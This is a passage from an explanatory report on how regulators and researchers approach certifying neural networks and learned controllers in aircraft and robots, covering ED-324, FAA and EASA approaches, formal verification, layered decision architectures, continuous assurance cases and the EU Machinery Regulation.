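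| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft, due by 31 December 2026 | levels C and D only | EUROCAE; Bezzecchi and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning companion to ED-324 | draft, due by 30 June 2027 | gaps in ED-324 for this kind of learning | EUROCAE |

When EASA (2026) announced the third issue of its concept paper, it noted that Level 3 could include operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Developers can train a network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't mean accepting aircraft that learn in flight. The dogfighting agents could be frozen this way if they were proposed for a civil aircraft, whereas the quadrotor updated its controller while flying. The FAA also separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and plans to approve only frozen networks at first.

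EASA and the FAA are both involved in ED-324. EASA is concerned about timing, because it needs the standard for its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It would prefer that developers set requirements for measurable properties of the network, such as its precision, its expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output.

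The FAA has a point that a careful development process does not show that the network on board is a good one, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values can behave differently. But measurements cover only some of the inputs, and records of the data and training can at least show where those measurements are least likely to be representative. ED-324 also includes verification of the trained model, so it and the FAA differ in emphasis.

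### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

The FAA has preferred to start with particular products. Collins Aerospace proposed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

Collins first gave the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions in which it would work, how the company had collected the data and trained the network, and the results of accuracy and reliability tests. They then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. The FAA made no concession for the network being only one part of the software.

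Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as a demonstration that existing processes can certify machine learning. Darren Cofer, who also described the monitors for taxiing, works for Collins. The agreement is narrower than that claim suggests. It settles how Collins can show compliance, a step before approval of the equipment, and it concerns a function that cannot steer the aircraft. It therefore gives little indication of whether the FAA would accept a network whose bad output could cause an accident before a pilot noticed.

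Ford, a speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, sees no need to reinvent assurance. In Ford's view, engineers should verify what a feature does and how it affects safety, whether or not it contains a network. This works well for Recommended Cruise Level, because engineers can compare the network's answer with that of the conventional calculation. A network that recognises people on a runway has no equivalent calculation, so engineers have to rely on labelled images.

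According to EASA's AI roadmap, developers in Europe have used the agency's concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named warning pilots that they may overrun the runway and detecting other air traffic as likely early uses. Both reports describe expectations, so neither shows that EASA has approved either use. EASA's September 2026 summary of its own work lists guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product, though it might have left one out.

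### Where formal proofs fit

Regulators already accept formal methods for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring methods for neural networks, including formal analysis and runtime monitors.

A proof could restore part of the missing link between requirements and implementation. For example, a proof of the ACAS Xu requirement about an intruder straight ahead would show an auditor that the network as a whole meets it, although the auditor still could not point to the parameters that implement it. A verifier could also supply one of the FAA's measurements, because it can bound how much the output changes for every small disturbance in a region.

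Proofs help less with TaxiNet because it has no complete specification. A proof that changing a few pixels barely changes its output would be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not show that the original output was correct.

### Proving the decisions separately

Engineers can also exclude learning from the part of the system that makes the important decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposed certifying autonomous systems in three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control and adaptation, the rules layer applies rules for foreseeable situations, and the principles layer decides what to do when the rules conflict or give no answer. On an unmanned aircraft, the reactions layer might hold it level in gusts and the rules layer might make it give way to other traffic. If the engine failed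 and landing at any available site would break a rule, the principles layer would choose the site.

The upper layers can use a symbolic decision-maker, a program that reasons with explicit facts and rules. A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, can then verify that the decision-maker always follows its rules. Engineers can handle the learned parts separately, with tests, statistical evidence or monitors. Like SOTER's decision module, the decision-maker relies on perception that may be wrong, so it can follow every rule and still land the aircraft among people whom a camera network missed.

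Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe the same choice as a compromise, since symbolic methods are often easier to understand and verify while learned ones usually scale better. Their report records and expands on discussions among 30 participants at a June 2024 workshop, so it gives specialists' judgement and is not a systematic review. They consider how to assure autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

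Several of the workshop's 11 case studies divide the work in this way. One team used model checking on the rules that govern a domestic robot's behaviour. Another team verified the networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater robot that follows pipes and, separately, parts of the robot's control loop. A third project checked 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Its monitors detected faults the team had deliberately introduced, but tests on real hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

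### Keeping an assurance case up to date

The continual assurance that DARPA called for needs an assurance case that changes with the system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that would keep the case up to date through design, operation and later changes.

In their framework, the assurance case is a diagram of claims, each linked to its evidence. Some claims are also labelled with the name of a runtime monitor. If the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, the links show which claims the change may affect. Engineers then decide whether to repeat a proof, run a simulation or review the claim by hand, depending on the cost and risk.

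The example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A supervising controller slows the robot if the radiation exceeds one limit and stops it for recovery above a higher limit. A low battery ends the mission. The controller is a small set of written rules, so model checkers can explore all its behaviour. One, FDR4, checked whether the model functions correctly, and another, PRISM, calculated the probabilities of different outcomes.

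If the robot has a 2% chance of aborting on each of the patrol's four legs, it completes the patrol 92% of the time, which supports a claim that it does so at least 90% of the time. If an ageing battery raises the chance of aborting to 5% per leg, the completion rate falls to 81% and the claim fails. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a plugin that regenerates this part of the assurance case whenever the PRISM requirements or results change. Engineers still have to link results from FDR4 by hand.

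The group implemented only the design phase. The runtime monitors and the process for handling later changes remain proposals, and the robot scenario is illustrative. The verified controller does not learn, so the example does not address the hardest problem for machine learning. Producing new evidence after a neural network is updated could mean collecting new data and measuring the network's errors again, which a plugin cannot do by itself.

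### Self-evolving machines on the ground

Ground robots in Europe come under product law. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers industrial robots. It includes rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which aviation regulators have so far kept out of their first approvals. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess any safety component that has such behaviour through machine learning, which might include a learned detector that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near.

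The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct it at any time. The first requirement resembles runtime assurance, since a manufacturer could meet it with fixed limits that the learning software cannot change. The term "self-evolving" most clearly describes software that continues to learn after sale. It is less clear whether the term also covers networks that the manufacturer froze before sale, which make up most of the learned components in today's robots.
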